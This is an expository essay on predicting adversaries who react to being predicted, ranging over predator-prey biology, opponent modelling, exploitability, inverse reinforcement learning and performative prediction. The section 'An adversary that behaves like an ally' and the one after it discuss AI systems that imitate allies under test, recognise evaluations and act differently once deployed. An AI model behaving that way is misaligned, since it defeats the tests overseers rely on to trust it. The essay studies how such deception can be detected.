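# Predator models of agents: predicting adversaries who react to being predicted

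## What a predator model is and what corpus prediction trains

A predator model represents another agent as something that pursues a goal against the modeller, watches how the modeller predicts it, and changes its behaviour in response. In hunting, the plainest case, a hunter that can tell which way its prey will bolt can aim ahead of it, and prey that can tell when the hunter will lunge can leave sooner. Poker players, fraud investigators, securities traders, and AI systems that negotiate or trade on someone's behalf face the same kind of problem. The language models behind many of these AI systems learned much of what they can do by predicting recorded text. Recorded text doesn't change in response to being predicted, but an opponent who notices the prediction can do something else. It is an open question how far skill at predicting text carries over to predicting such an opponent, especially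 one unlike anything in the recorded text.

"Predator model" is not an established term. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) surveys the nearest field, in which researchers build models that predict another agent's actions, goals or beliefs. The field is usually called "modelling other agents" or "opponent modelling", and neither name implies hostility. *Model-Based Opponent Modeling* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) uses "opponent" even for a collaborator. Other relevant work falls under performative prediction, learning in games and adversarial robustness.

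### The cost of being predictable

The tentacled snake, which hunts fish in the ponds and slow streams of Southeast Asia, exploits a reflex that makes a startled fish bend into a C shape and shoot away from whatever startled it. The snake waits with its body curved into a J until a fish swims into the hollow, then twitches its body just before it strikes. The fish flees from the twitch, often straight towards the jaws. If the fish is at a right angle to the jaws, the reflex carries it sideways, and the snake strikes where the fish's head is about to be.

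Catania (2010), in *Born Knowing*, tested whether snakes have to learn this. Ten laboratory-born snakes that had never hunted live fish struck at a minnow beneath a clear plastic sheet. In 100 trials, the twitch set off 88 escapes, 74 of them away from the snake's body, and the strikes passed on average 5.3 millimetres to the far side of the fish's starting position. A strike lasts 30 to 40 milliseconds, too short for the snake to correct its aim. Two more snakes struck over glass, where the fish never fled, but still aimed to the side.

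In effect, the snake is born with a prediction of fish behavior that natural selection fitted over many generations of fish, and the prediction works because the fish do not change their behavior in response. Catania expects no counter-adaptation because the snake is rare and the reflex usually serves fish well. A forum post, *more on predicting agents*, describes this kind of asymmetry, where one side can predict the other but cannot be predicted back, as one route to a decisive advantage.

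Many animals zigzag, spin or loop when they flee, and groups scatter in several directions at once. Biologists call such behaviour "protean" when it is too irregular for a pursuer to predict in detail. On the classic account, natural selection produced this irregularity, partly because a predator cannot learn to counter escapes that follow no pattern.

Experimental support for the idea is patchy. In one experiment reviewed in *Behavioral anatomy of a hunt*, people steering a digital predator caught predictable targets more often than protean ones. In another, in virtual reality, protean movement reduced people's accuracy only when it combined with predictable movement to make a more complex path. *Unpredictability of escape trajectory explains predator evasion ability and microhabitat preference* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2017) links erratic paths to successful evasion in desert rodents.

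In *Responsive robotic prey reveal how predators adapt to predictability in escape tactics*, Szopa-Comley and Ioannou (2022) found that capture times did not differ between predictable and unpredictable prey when real predators had time to adjust. They gave each blue acara cichlid 20 trials with an artificial prey item that a robot pulled away once the fish came within 27 centimetres. For some fish the prey always fled at the same angle, and for others the angle was random every time. Fish facing predictable prey approached faster if their prey always fled directly away from them. Fish facing random prey approached at middling speeds and accelerated harder in the chase when the prey fled at a sharp angle.

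So the fish could not predict prey that moved randomly, but this did not help the prey, because the fish could fall back on a way of hunting that needed no prediction. That may not hold for every predator. The robot prey fled fairly slowly and in a straight line, and Szopa-Comley and Ioannou think unpredictability may work better against ambush predators, which cannot adjust a strike once it has begun. *The scent of fear makes sea urchins go ballistic* reports a case that fits: urchins that sensed a slow, pursuing snail moved along straighter paths, presumably because speed helps more than unpredictability against such a pursuer. Being predictable seems to do the most harm against an opponent that must commit to an action before it sees yours.

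### Five things one might predict

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, distinguished two devils that a scientist or a general might face. As Najafi and Galison (2003) explain in *The Ontology of the Enemy*, the Augustinian devil is an enemy that cannot change the rules. Nature can be such an enemy, since its laws are hard to find but do not change to thwart anyone. The Manichean devil bluffs and switches strategy in order to win. These are the two ends of a range, and the cases in between call for different methods.

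| What one predicts | Example | Pursues a goal? | Opposed to the predictor? | Responds to the predictor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Tomorrow's rain | No | No | No |
| Fixed opponent | A program that plays preset frequencies | No | Only through the rules of the game | No |
| Self-interested agent that adapts | A driver who picks a road after hearing the traffic forecast | Yes | Only by accident | Yes |
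| Hostile agent that does not adapt | A burglar who has never heard of your alarm | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reactive adversary | A card player who has spotted your habits | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The burglar, unlike the preset program, has an aim. Knowing that aim helps predict behaviour nobody has recorded, since the burglar will look for the valuables even in an unfamiliar house. The driver spoils the traffic forecast without meaning to. This is performative prediction, where issuing or acting on a forecast changes the thing it forecasts. A reactive adversary's behaviour also depends on the predictor's forecasts or actions, but the adversary gains when they fail. Only this one of the five calls for a predator model in the full sense.

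Real cases move from one row to another. Ankit Maloo's essay *Experts Have World Models. LLMs Have Word Models* describes a trader who acts on a profitable signal. Others detect the trades and the profit shrinks. Then someone starts trading just ahead of the trader, and eventually someone fakes the signal. Faking the signal requires a model of the person who relies on it, whereas copying a profitable trade requires only self-interest.

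Novelty is a separate difficulty that can arise in any row of the table; a storm, for example, may be unlike any on record. Wiener encountered it during the Second World War, when he tried to build a device that would tell anti-aircraft gunners where a bomber was going to be. A shell could take 20 seconds to arrive. The device tracked the aircraft by radar, built a statistical description of its last several tens of seconds of flight, and extrapolated. By Galison's account, the predictions seemed uncannily accurate a second or two ahead but were useless at ten. Data from one pilot was also a poor basis for predicting another, even if the new pilot knew nothing about the device's forecasts. A reactive adversary without precedent in the data presents both difficulties. Past behaviour is of little help in predicting it, and whatever the predictor does learn may go out of date because the predictor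 used it.

### Policies, best responses and opponent models

An agent is anything that selects actions in pursuit of a goal. Its *policy*, usually written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each situation s. A *best response* is the policy that gets the most reward against a given opponent policy, but it may do terribly against a different one.

An *opponent model* is any representation that a player uses to predict another player's actions, whether or not the other player adapts. A predator model is an opponent model that also includes the opponent's view of the modeller and how the opponent will act on that view.

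Yu and colleagues test their method against three types of opponent: one with a fixed policy, one that keeps learning during play, and one that also reasons about the player it faces. The method starts with a simple model fitted by maximum likelihood, that is, with the parameters that make the opponents' recorded actions most probable. More records improve this model when the opponent's policy is fixed, but they point out that it always lags behind a learning opponent, whose policy has changed since the records were made.

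### What next-token training measures

Developers train a language model in much the same way, on text in place of game moves. They cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjust the model so that it gives high probability to each token on the basis of the tokens before it. The measure of error is the *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually came next. Averaged over a text of T tokens, it is

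$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log_2 p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, x_t for the token at position t, and p_θ for the probability that the model assigns. A token to which the model gave probability one half costs 1 bit. At one quarter the cost is 2 bits, and at one in a thousand it is about 10. Minimising this quantity and maximising likelihood are the same thing.

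*Corpus prediction* means training a system to assign high probability to recorded data that its predictions cannot affect. In the formula, the parameters θ appear only inside p, and the tokens x are constants. Changing θ during training changes the score but not the text, because the text has already been written.

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that developers make the same assumption in later stages of development, when they tune a model against a frozen scoring model and then measure it on fixed tests. They express this using transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in situation s leads to situation s′. The standard set-up for a single learner treats P as fixed, whatever policy the learner adopts. Once other agents observe the policy and adjust to it, the effective probabilities depend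 on the policy, and the problem becomes a Markov game, a game over many steps in which the players' policies shape one another. This part of the position paper establishes that the two kinds of problem differ, but experiments are needed to measure how much performance real systems lose as a result.

### Exploitability

Rock-paper-scissors is simple enough to show the whole difference. The winner of a round gains 1 point, the loser loses 1, and a draw scores 0. A bot plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%, choosing independently each round. Someone records many thousands of its rounds and trains a predictor on them.

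The best possible predictor gives exactly those frequencies. Its average log loss is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits a round, and more data cannot lower it. The best response to the forecast is always to play paper, which beats rock in half the rounds and loses to scissors in a quarter of them, for an average gain of 0.25 a round. Always playing rock would break even, and always playing scissors would lose an average of 0.25.

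The *exploitability* of a policy is how much a best-responding opponent can win from it beyond the value of the game, which is what that opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. In symbols,

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} u(\pi', \pi) - v$$

where u(π′, π) is the average winnings of an opponent playing π′ against π, and v is the value of the game to that opponent. In rock-paper-scissors v is zero, so the bot's exploitability is 0.25. Constant paper has an exploitability of 1, since an opponent who plays scissors beats it every round. In taking full advantage of the bot, the player has adopted a policy four times as exploitable as the bot's own.

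Playing each move a third of the time reduces exploitability to zero, but it also wins nothing from the bot on average. Poker has the same trade-off, and Wiener used it to describe his Manichean devil. *Norbert Wiener's Animal/Machine* quotes him as saying that a player bluffs partly to win the hand and partly so that the other side cannot profit from being sure that no bluff is coming.

A reactive adversary in the bot's place plays rock, paper and scissors 50, 25 and 25 percent of the time while the records accumulate, then switches to constant scissors as soon as it sees constant paper. The predictor gave scissors a probability of one quarter, so its log loss rises from 1.5 bits a round to 2, an increase that would not look alarming on a training chart. The player goes from gaining 0.25 a round to losing 1.

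The two opponents also left identical records, so a predictor could be perfect on every recorded round and still have no basis for telling which of them it was about to face. The records were identical only because nobody had tried playing constant paper. If the log had included such attempts and the scissors that followed, a predictor could have identified the adversary. What a predictor can learn about adversaries from a corpus therefore depends partly on whether anyone in the corpus provoked them.

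This raises three questions. Can a system predict a reactive adversary that may be predicting the system in turn? If so, what training would teach it to, given that a corpus contains many stories about people outwitting one another but no replies to the system's own forecasts? And if the adversary stays unpredictable, what can the system do that still works, as the cichlids' response did when they could not tell which way the prey would turn?

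## Inferring goals to predict behaviour never observed

Knowing a burglar's aim and beliefs helps to predict what the burglar will do in an unfamiliar house. A burglar who thinks the owners are away until Sunday will probably come before then. The main hope for predicting an adversary unlike any in the data is to infer what it wants and believes, and then work out what it would do.

### Predicting the outcome without the moves

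The philosopher Daniel Dennett named this strategy the *intentional stance*. The predictor treats its target as a rational agent, works out what the target ought to believe and want given its place in the world, and expects it to act on those beliefs to get what it wants. The predictor doesn't need to know what goes on inside the target. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps people anticipate how bears will act as the climate changes.

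Lancaster University's *Instrumentalism 2* reproduces a passage in which Dennett compares a Martian, who predicts people by charting physical paths, with an Earthling, who thinks about their beliefs and desires. The Earthling knows that someone who gets out of a car to buy a bottle will get back in. The Martian sees only a mass of branching paths, so the Earthling's prediction looks like magic.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, makes a similar point with chess. A weak player cannot predict Garry Kasparov's moves, but can predict that he will beat an ordinary grandmaster. Someone who spreads probability evenly over 30 legal moves has a log loss of about 4.9 bits a move. If they give Kasparov a 90% chance of winning and he wins, their log loss on the result is only 0.15 bits.

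The forecast that Kasparov will probably win relies on knowing what he is trying to do and how good he is at it compared with his opponent. It is useful to someone betting on the game, but less useful to the opponent, who needs to know where the attack is coming from.

### Why actions do not reveal goals

The rules of chess define Kasparov's goal. Elsewhere, an observer usually has to infer an agent's goal from its actions. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the observer knows the environment and the agent's policy, and looks for a reward function that would make that policy optimal. The reward function assigns a number to each state.

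More than one reward usually fits the observed behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace this ambiguity to three causes. First, a reward that is the same everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits whatever the agent does. Second, doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, leaves behaviour unchanged, but this is as harmless as switching from dollars to cents. The third cause is the serious one, because two rewards that differ in substance can both make the observed actions optimal.

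Amin and Singh illustrate this with a maze in which an agent always takes a shortest path to a square x and stays there. Two explanations fit every recorded action. One is that only x carries a reward. The other is that another square, y, carries a smaller reward, and the agent passes through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it.

If the walls are moved so that x is 11 steps away and y is 4 steps away in another direction, an agent that cares only about x walks the 11 steps. An agent that also values y may settle there instead. If each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.8, settling at y is better when y is worth more than 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of x's value. The agent's behaviour in the first maze gives no evidence about which it would do.

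A common response to ambiguity about the reward, according to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), is to add assumptions until only one reward fits. This gives a definite answer, but the answer comes partly from the assumptions. The ambiguity does no harm if all the rewards that fit lead to the same behaviour in the situations that matter. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this point for an observer who only wants to compute an optimal policy, and so needs only a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one.

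Watching the agent in more than one environment is a better remedy. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that two environments are typically enough to determine the reward up to a constant, if they differ in the right way. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for several experts who share a reward but face different dynamics.

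Amin and Singh let the experimenter design the environments. The experimenter first finds the agent's best and worst states by having it choose between pairs of states. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent, which shows how much the agent values the state. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

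They also simulated a more realistic experimenter who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With 100 random mazes to choose from, but only one maze per estimate, even the best estimate was wrong by more than 5 on some square.

Beliefs make goals harder to infer, because a different belief can explain the same action as well as a different goal can. A driver who passes the airport turning may not want to reach the airport, or may think the road is closed. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) assigned language-model agents motivations and belief systems, with the belief systems taken from a role-playing game, and used neural networks to infer both from the agents' actions. Some motivations were easy to recognise. An agent driven by wealth, for example, kept going for resources. Recovery of belief systems levelled off at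 24%, and a network with three times as many parameters did no better. An agent that helps another may be altruistic, may expect a favour in return or may be building a coalition.

### What past behaviour can rule out

A predictor may only need to know that the agent will not do one particular thing, rather than exactly what its goals and beliefs are. Bellot, Richens and Everitt work out when past behaviour can justify ruling out an action.

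They assume that the agent is guided by a *world model*, an internal account of what causes what. They write this as a structural causal model, a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its causes and some unobserved factors. The system need not contain these equations, as long as they describe its choices. The agent makes the decision with the highest expected utility according to this model. The observer sees the agent's decisions, the circumstances and the resulting utility. Finally, they assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer has watched it.

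Many world models make the same predictions about the environment where the agent was observed but different predictions about a new one, and the observer cannot tell which of them the agent has. For any two decisions, Bellot and colleagues define the *preference gap* as the agent's expected utility from the first minus its expected utility from the second. If the gap is positive in every model that fits the data, the observer can rule out the second decision. They call an agent *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if only one remains.

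In their worked example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Patients fall into five hidden types, each making up 20% of the population. The variable Z describes blood pressure.

| Patient type | Z | With treatment 0 | With treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Ill | Well |
| 2 | 0 | Ill | Well |
| 3 | 0 | Well | Ill |
| 4 | 1 | Well | Well |
| 5 | 0 | Ill | Ill |

Treatment 1 works for 60% of these patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so the AI prefers treatment 1. It then moves to a population in which everyone also takes a second drug that sets Z to 1. Which treatment will it choose now?

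For types 1 and 4 nothing has changed. Both do well on treatment 1, and only type 4 does well on treatment 0. Nobody has seen the other 60% of patients with Z equal to 1, so treatment 1 could help 40% to 100% of the new population, and treatment 0 could help 20% to 80%. The preference gap in favour of treatment 1 could therefore be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the gap in favour of treatment 0 as low as 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Neither is positive, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

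Bellot and colleagues give two world models that both reproduce the table exactly. In the first, treatment 1 would help 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 would help 20%. In the second, treatment 1 would help 40% and treatment 0 would help 80%. An AI with the first model keeps prescribing treatment 1, and an AI with the second switches to treatment 0.

When the outcome is simply good (Y = 1) or bad (Y = 0) and the agent has no further information about the case, their condition for ruling out decision d* in favour of decision d reduces to

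$$P_{d}(Z=z,\,Y=1) + P_{d^*}(Z=z,\,Y=0) > 1$$

where z is the value that Z takes in the new environment, and each P is a frequency in the old one under the decision in the subscript. Suppose instead that 90% of the original patients already had Z equal to 1, that 80% of all patients had Z equal to 1 and did well on treatment 1, and that 50% had Z equal to 1 and did badly on treatment 0. The sum is then 1.3, and the observer can be sure that the AI will not choose treatment 0.

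If the decision doesn't affect Z, neither term can exceed the share of old cases in which Z had its new value. The observer can therefore rule something out only if Z had that value in more than half of the old cases. This requirement is hard to meet for an adversary without precedent.

The bounds get tighter when the observer has seen the agent in several environments, and looser as the assumptions weaken. If the AI's beliefs may differ from the true frequencies by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, the worst-case gaps fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88. If the AI knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, both gaps fall to −1, the lowest possible value, so past behaviour rules out nothing.

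The observer also has to know the agent's goal. Bellot and colleagues consider an AI that has learned to pursue its own notion of health instead of the recorded one. If at least 90% of the patients recorded as healthy are also healthy by the AI's notion, the worst-case gaps are −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two notions relate, the gaps are again −1.

Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that these results also hold only in a world without feedback loops. An adversary who responds to the forecast creates such a loop.

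### Whether capable agents have world models

The assumption that a world model guides the agent has some mathematical support. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned to predict its environment, whatever its design or training.

In their theorem, the environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) never change. The agent sees the whole state, has at least two actions to choose from, and doesn't randomise. Each goal it is given can be a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest probability any agent could achieve.

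The proof gets predictions out of the agent by offering it bets. Suppose that one wants to know how often action a in state s leads to state s′. The agent gets a choice between two goals. One is to try the action 100 times and reach s′ at most k times, and the other is to reach it more than k times. The agent's first action commits it to one or the other, and a competent agent picks the likelier. If the true probability is one half, its choice will switch when k is somewhere near 50. Anyone who can question the agent in this way can read the probability off the switch, with an error of at most

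$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where P is the true probability. With P at one half and δ at 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for goals of depth 101 and 0.0075 for goals of depth 10,001. Agents that only care about the immediate result of their next action are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal without its policy containing any information about the transition probabilities.

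They also tried the method on agents trained in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error was still low. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise and do not see the whole state. For agents that randomise, δ must be below one half.

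Competence is still essential. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that, without it, one can construct a false model of the environment that makes the agent's policy look competent.

This supports taking the intentional stance towards capable agents, but the method is hard to use on an adversary. Richens and colleagues point out that planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model, and their own method derives a world model from a policy and a goal. Each needs two of the three, but the observer of an adversary that hides its goal has only the part of the policy that the adversary lets people see. The adversary is also unlikely to pursue whatever goals the observer gives it. Because the theorem assumes fixed transition probabilities, it excludes environments in which other agents adapt to the one being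 studied, the same omission that Trivedi and colleagues criticise.

### An adversary that behaves like an ally

Methods that infer goals usually assume that the agent pursues its goals openly. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a system that infers an agent's goal from the start of its path, assuming the agent takes close to the shortest route. The paper acknowledges that an agent choosing its route adversarially would break the connection between intention and behaviour.

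Suppose that 1% of the agents of some kind are adversaries and the rest are allies, and that in every situation anyone observes, an adversary does exactly what an ally would do. Bayes' rule gives the odds after seeing data D:

$$\frac{P(\text{adversary}\mid D)}{P(\text{ally}\mid D)} = \frac{P(\text{adversary})}{P(\text{ally})} \times \frac{P(D\mid \text{adversary})}{P(D\mid \text{ally})}$$

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. It is 1 for each observation because both types behave identically, so each observation leaves the odds at 1 to 99. After 10,000 observations of good behaviour, the probability that the agent is an adversary is still 1%.

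The argument shows only that the observer's final estimate is the same as their initial one, not that adversaries are common. The initial estimate must have come from another source, such as knowledge of how the agent came to exist.

It also depends on the imitation being almost perfect. If an adversary slipped once per 1,000 situations on average, its chance of getting through 10,000 without a slip would be about 1 in 22,000. A clean record would then cut the 1% probability to less than one in two million. If it slipped once per million situations, the same record would cut the probability only to 0.99%. So the practical disagreement is about how good the imitation is. An impulsive thief will probably slip, but a patient agent that knows what the observer is looking for may not.

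*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a general version of this for tests of AI systems. If two types of system behave identically in every interaction that a test can produce, no score or decision rule based on the test can tell them apart, no matter how much data the test collects. This holds even if the systems behave differently everywhere else.

In an illustration from the paper, three agents cross a grid containing lava. All 1,000 layouts in the test have guardrails, but only half of the layouts outside it do. The first agent always avoids the lava. The second needs the guardrails to find its way and fails without them. The third has the goal of saving steps and takes a risky shortcut when guardrails are sparse. All three take the safe path in the test. The second and third would both be dangerous outside it, but only the third is pursuing a goal that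 the test did not reveal.

The intentional stance is still useful here because the observer can use it to predict what the agent would do if it were an adversary. An employee who plans to embezzle will behave honestly while the sums are small and the auditors are watching. The danger comes when the employee first has sole control of a large account. This prediction doesn't help determine whether the employee is honest, but the employer can use it to decide where to require a second signature.

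### Making the two behave differently

To learn more, the observer needs evidence that an adversary and an ally would produce at different rates. New situations may provide it, since they resolved the ambiguity in the maze, but the inverse reinforcement learning results assume that the agent pursues its reward in every experiment. An adversary that cares about what happens after the experiment has a reason to choose as an ally would, and the experimenter would then confidently infer the wrong reward. Varied situations work best when the agent hasn't anticipated them or doesn't recognise them as tests (recognising a test is called evaluation awareness).

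How much an agent can change its behaviour between tests and real use depends on how well it can tell them apart. Santos-Grueiro proves that, if the two settings are equally likely, the total variation distance between the agent's actions in them is at most √(2I), where I is the information, measured with natural logarithms, that its observations carry about which setting it is in. If I is 0.005, the probability of any action can differ by at most 10 percentage points, which is still a lot for an action as harmful as emptying a bank account. If I is zero, the agent has to behave the same way in both settings, so an adversary must either risk exposure in the test or behave well in real use.

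A test can also require an adversary to give up something it values to keep imitating an ally. Suppose an adversary values a future betrayal at 100 and thinks it has a 50% chance of getting that far, so staying hidden is worth 50 to it. If a test offers a temptation worth 10, the adversary will refuse, just as an ally would, and the observer learns nothing. The adversary would accept a temptation worth 60, which would distinguish it from an ally, but the observer has to put something that valuable at risk, or convincingly appear to.

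Small losses can have the same effect if they add up. If an adversary loses 1 in every round that it behaves well and an ally loses nothing, an adversary that expects to wait more than 50 rounds for its chance will do better to stop pretending immediately. For this to work, the observer needs a rough idea of what the adversary wants, because otherwise it is hard to know what would tempt or harm it.

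Suppose 80% of adversaries fail a demanding test and all allies pass it. Passing once reduces the probability that an agent is an adversary from 1% to about 0.2%. Passing again may reduce it little further, because the adversaries that passed the first time may be the patient ones, which would pass every time.

The remaining option is to use evidence other than behaviour. An employer can check references, and a bank can trace where money came from. With an AI system, developers can examine the training data and the computations inside the model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural and internal evidence. It judges an agent's actions against both the facts and the beliefs indicated by its internal representations, which helps to distinguish an agent with mistaken beliefs from one with a different goal.

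By Bayes' rule, an internal signal helps to the extent that it is more common in adversaries than in allies. A signal ten times as common in adversaries would raise the probability that an agent is an adversary from 1% to about 9%, even if its conduct had been faultless. It is hard to confirm that a signal differs in this way, because doing so requires agents whose goals the observer already knows. Santos-Grueiro regards internal evidence as a possible solution, but notes that nobody has established which internal features correspond to reliably good behaviour and which only reflect habits that hold in the test.

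## When a prediction changes the behaviour it predicts

Predicting an agent by inferring what it wants works best when the agent never hears the prediction, because a prediction it hears becomes one of the causes of its behaviour. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this made economic forecasting impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the activity it described.

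Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, recount an argument that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon made in the 1950s. In this argument, R(p) is the outcome that follows when someone publishes the forecast p, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. The graph of R runs from the left side of a square to the right side. As long as R has no jumps, the graph must meet the square's rising diagonal at some point, where R(p) = p. The forecast at that point comes true even though everyone has heard it. The argument doesn't tell the forecaster how to find this point.

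### Retraining on data that the model changed

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, turned this into a problem in machine learning. Deploying a model with parameters θ produces data z from a distribution D(θ), and the loss ℓ(z; θ) measures the model's error on z. The *performative risk* is the model's average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\, \ell(z;\theta)$$

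A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk. A *performatively stable* model does at least as well as any other on the data that it produces itself:

$$\theta_{PO} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\, \ell(z;\theta) \qquad\quad \theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}\, \ell(z;\theta)$$

In corpus prediction, D is the same for every θ, so the two definitions coincide.

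Developers usually respond to shifting data by retraining. They collect the data that appeared under the current model, fit a new model, deploy it and repeat. A stable model is one that retraining leaves unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

where ε limits how far the data distribution moves when the parameters change by one unit, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss as a function of the parameters, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes with the parameters or the data. If people react too strongly, each new model disturbs the data more than retraining can correct.

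Suppose a traffic service forecasts the number of cars on a bypass, in hundreds above normal. When the forecast is θ, the true average is 10 + eθ. Drivers avoid roads they expect to be busy, so e is negative. The service minimises squared error, so each retraining sets the forecast to the average it has just observed. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so retraining converges if e is between −1 and 1.

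With e = −0.5, retraining from a forecast of 0 gives forecasts of 10, 5, 7.5 and 6.25, which settle near 6.67. With e = −1.5, it gives 10, −5 and 17.5, and each error is 1.5 times as large as the last. Yet a forecast of 4 would have been exactly right, since 10 − 1.5 × 4 = 4.

The service could have found the self-consistent forecast by moving only halfway to each new average. This gives forecasts of 5, 3.75 and 4.06, which soon converge to 4. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives a faster method for cases where the average responds linearly to the forecast. The first retraining raised the forecast by 10 and the second lowered it by 15, so e must be −15/10, and the self-consistent forecast is 10/(1 + 1.5) = 4. The paper also shows that penalising large forecasts can make retraining converge. With a penalty of δ times the square of the forecast, retraining converges whenever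 the size of e is below 1 + δ. With δ = 1, the forecasts settle at 2.86 while traffic averages 5.71, so the service still has to correct for the penalty.

Hardt notes that the two-step method identifies e only if drivers react the same way in both rounds. Drivers have no reason to disguise how they react, but an adversary who knew about the method could react one way for those two rounds and differently afterwards.

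In the traffic example the stable forecast is also optimal, as long as the forecast affects only the average. The stable forecast is not optimal in one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, where the forecast changes the bias of a coin. Suppose the chance of heads is 60%, plus 0.3 points for every point by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The stable forecast is 64.3%, which is exactly right once published. A forecast of 75% produces heads only 67.5% of the time, but its average squared error is lower, at 0.225 instead of 0.230, because it makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing error by changing the outcome *steering*, in contrast to learning.

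### People who game a known rule

In *strategic classification*, people change what they show a classifier so that it gives them a better decision. For example, loan applicants who know how a bank scores them may open or close credit lines. An applicant with true features x chooses the altered features x′ that maximise u(x′, θ) − c(x′, x), where u is the benefit of being scored on x′ by the bank's model θ, and c is the cost of changing x to x′.

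This is a special case of performative prediction. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) explains that work on performative prediction usually assumes that behaviour changes smoothly with the model, whereas the other models it surveys start from what the agents want. Knowing what the agents want lets the bank predict their response to a rule it has never tried.

Suppose the bank wants to lend to people whose true score is at least 50. A loan is worth 10 to an applicant, and each point of faked improvement costs 1. If the bank sets the cutoff at 50, applicants with true scores between 40 and 50 will fake their way to a loan. If it sets the cutoff at 60, faking is worthwhile only for people whose true score is above 50, and the bank wants to lend to them anyway. The disadvantage is that creditworthy people with scores between 50 and 60 now have to fake to get a loan.

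The bank in this example moves first and chooses the rule that works best after everyone has responded. Perdomo and colleagues show that this rule is the performatively optimal model. They also prove that retraining reaches a stable classifier if applicants respond weakly enough. Their simulations used real credit data but invented the applicants' responses, which were changes to features such as their number of open credit lines.

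An adversary who wants the bank to be wrong, and not just to get a loan, has no reason to respond smoothly.

### An adversary who waits for the forecast

Suppose an adversary controls whether an event happens and sees the forecast p before deciding. It makes the event happen if p is below one half and prevents it otherwise. The squared error is (1 − p)² in the first case and p² in the second, so it is always at least 0.25 and equals 0.25 only when p is one half. The forecaster therefore does best by forecasting 50% every time, as someone who knew nothing about the event would.

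Perdomo and colleagues use this case to show that a stable model may not exist. Retraining makes the forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Simon's argument fails too, because the response jumps from 1 to 0 at one half and so never crosses the diagonal.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam used a similar construction in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's programme for a formal logic of induction. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short version of the proof. Suppose some program could eventually learn to predict every sequence of 0s and 1s that a computer can generate. We can build a sequence by always choosing a next digit to which the program, given the sequence so far, assigns a probability of one half or less. A computer can carry out every step, so it can generate this sequence. But the program never gives the correct next digit more than a 50% chance, so it does not learn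 the sequence, which contradicts the assumption.

A predictor that averaged the forecasts of all computable predictors, weighting each by its past success, would escape the contradiction. Its total log loss would never exceed that of a given computable predictor by more than a constant, whatever the sequence. But Sterkenburg points out that no computer can run it.

The adversary doesn't have to be much more complex than its target. In Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), the program that defeats a predictor consists of the predictor plus a short instruction to do the opposite. Legg also proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a given complexity must be roughly that complex itself, where complexity means the length of the shortest program that generates the sequence or implements the predictor. A more complex predictor can therefore predict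 more opponents, but not one that runs a copy of it and inverts the output.

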